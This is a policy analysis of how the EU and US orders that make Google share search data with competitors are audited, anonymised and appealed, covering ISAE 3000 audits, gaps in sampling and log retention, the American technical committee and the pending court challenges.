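An independent auditor must examine a company before it receives the full dataset, again within six months after it starts using the data, and then every year. The auditors work to ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. They must give "reasonable assurance", which means a positive conclusion with high but not absolute confidence.

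Before a company gets access, the auditor writes what the decision calls a Level 1 report. It covers whether the company has credible plans to develop its own search engine and whether its safeguards are suitably designed. The yearly Level 2 report also covers whether the safeguards worked in practice, normally over at least 12 months. The first Level 2 report may cover only three months.

Auditors usually test samples, so they are much better at finding large-scale misuse than a single improper lookup. Suppose staff make 50,000 logged searches of the dataset in a year, five of which are attempts to find a neighbour. An auditor who reads 500 of the log entries at random has about a 5% chance of seeing even one of the five:

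1 − (1 − 500/50,000)^5 ≈ 0.049

The auditor would also have to recognise misuse. An engineer who types "quern lane ballina" into the company's search tool might be checking how well the engine handles street names. But a product team that wanted to add Google searches to millions of customer profiles would need to move a lot of data, write code and run it regularly. A competent auditor has a good chance of noticing that, unless the company deliberately hides it outside the audited systems.

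Audits therefore work best against mass re-identification, which the false alarms discussed earlier already make difficult, and worst against someone who looks up a particular person, an attack that neither side tested. Recipients could narrow this gap by using software to check every log entry for repeated searches on one street, surname or rare illness, and by asking staff to record a reason for such searches.

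Another weakness is that the audits cover only the separate environment and the people and contractors who touch the data. They must exclude the rest of the company as long as it stays separate, which keeps costs down and protects trade secrets. But if somebody has carried data out, the evidence will be in the part of the company that the auditor doesn't examine.

The log rule has a small flaw too. Recipients need to keep logs for only one year, but a yearly report covers at least 12 months. If a recipient deletes entries as soon as they are a year old, an auditor who starts after the period ends will find the earliest ones gone. Keeping logs for 18 months would fix this with little extra burden.

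Alphabet argued that contracts could not count as anonymisation, but it still asked for tighter oversight. It wanted the first check of the safeguards in operation after six months instead of the 15 in the April draft, and the final rules include this change. It also wanted the right to demand an interim audit when it had a good-faith suspicion of a breach. The European Commission says it can order extra audits itself. This prevents Google from using audits to harass competitors, but it relies on the Commission hearing about a problem.

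Google could help trace leaks by adding a few invented queries to each recipient's copy, different for each company. If a stolen file turned up online, those queries would show whose copy it came from. The Commission would have to approve this because Google may not otherwise alter the data, and recipients would need to know that some records were invented so they could allow for them.

### Who audits Google?

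Recipients have complained that these checks apply to them but not to Google. On a podcast in October 2026, Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo welcomed the Commission's method but said that no outside auditor checks Google's figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Google calculates the costs that determine the price and reports how much data its filters remove. Mähl said the scheme's success depends on enforcement.

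DuckDuckGo wants the data, and it complains about losing too much of it or paying too much. Google has a reason to remove too much. It may charge only the extra cost of sharing plus a limited return, so the income matters little to it, while it could lose a lot to better rivals. The price would even include the computing cost of running a detector that removes too much.

The complaint is slightly overstated, because the Commission may audit Google's costs and review its choice of detectors. The detectors must also be publicly available, so outsiders can test them on their own queries, though not on Google's.

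An outside audit would also help users, whom DuckDuckGo's argument leaves out. If the detectors miss home addresses, the technical measures are weaker than the Commission assumed, and the contracts have to cover a larger risk. An auditor could take a random sample of queries before and after filtering, have people label the personal details, and publish the share of those details the software missed and the share of harmless queries it removed. Google's quarterly reports to recipients will include the first figure, but Google will measure it itself.

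### The American order

Mehta did not have to decide what "anonymised" means. His judgment rests on antitrust law, and the United States has no general federal privacy law that sets a test for shared search logs. He could treat privacy as one consideration in designing a remedy.

Google must share user data from two systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue's records cover the query and its language, the user's location and device type, the results and features on the page, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on the page. RankEmbed's records include the logs used to train Google's model for rare queries. Google may charge only the marginal cost of supplying the data, and European companies cited this limit when they asked the Commission for cost-based prices.

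To count as a qualified competitor, a company must meet security standards, agree to regular security and privacy audits, show that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. These conditions resemble the European ones, but the American judgment sets out no equivalent of the four-step European filter, so much more depends on later decisions.

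Mehta accepted that user privacy was a valid concern but found that known techniques could deal with it. Such techniques exist, but each loses some data, and the finding leaves open how much loss would undermine the remedy. Anonymisation took up more than a third of the Commission's reasoning.

A technical committee of outside experts helps the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a group of states) carry out the judgment. It advises on security standards and privacy safeguards and conducts the audits. Google's objection to letting the plaintiffs alone decide on the safeguards has some merit, because they brought the case to help competitors and will want the data to be useful. But giving Google a veto would be worse, because it has an interest in making the data less useful to competitors. The committee is better placed to choose, provided that some of its members specialise in privacy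 and that it publishes its reasons, as the Commission did. The judge could then settle any dispute on a written record.

### Where the appeals stand

Google filed its notice of appeal against the American remedies on 16 January 2026, and the plaintiffs have appealed too. Both appeals are before the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. The remedies are due to last six years, so a long appeal could take up much of that time. Mehta refused in May to pause the order because sharing was still months away, so Google could make a stronger case for a pause once the first delivery has a date.

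Google went to the General Court in Luxembourg on 29 September 2026. It said that the Commission would force it to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Euronews reports that Google also objects to the lack of user knowledge and consent. Article 6(11) doesn't require consent for anonymised data, so the consent objection is weak unless Google also wins on anonymisation.

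During the proceedings, Google also claimed that the order expropriates its data and intellectual property. It complained that the Commission would not show it the minutes of four meetings with the EDPB about the anonymisation measures. A court could annul the decision over a procedural fault like this without ruling on contracts.

An appeal to the General Court doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google has asked for a suspension, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google must show that it has a serious case and that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the court weighs the interests on both sides. The argument about harm is plausible, because nobody can recall a leaked file or reliably remove its contents from trained models. The Commission can reply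 that only audited companies will receive the data and that a delay also harms competitors. Cases in the General Court often take years, so the decision on suspension may matter more than the final judgment.

Preparations have continued in the meantime. Google promised on its programme page to provide licence terms from 17 September and data samples from 16 November. One sample contains 5% of the real dataset, and an eligible company can buy it once it has a Level 1 report. Some real records could therefore leave Google before the main deliveries, which at the end of October were still due to start in January 2027.
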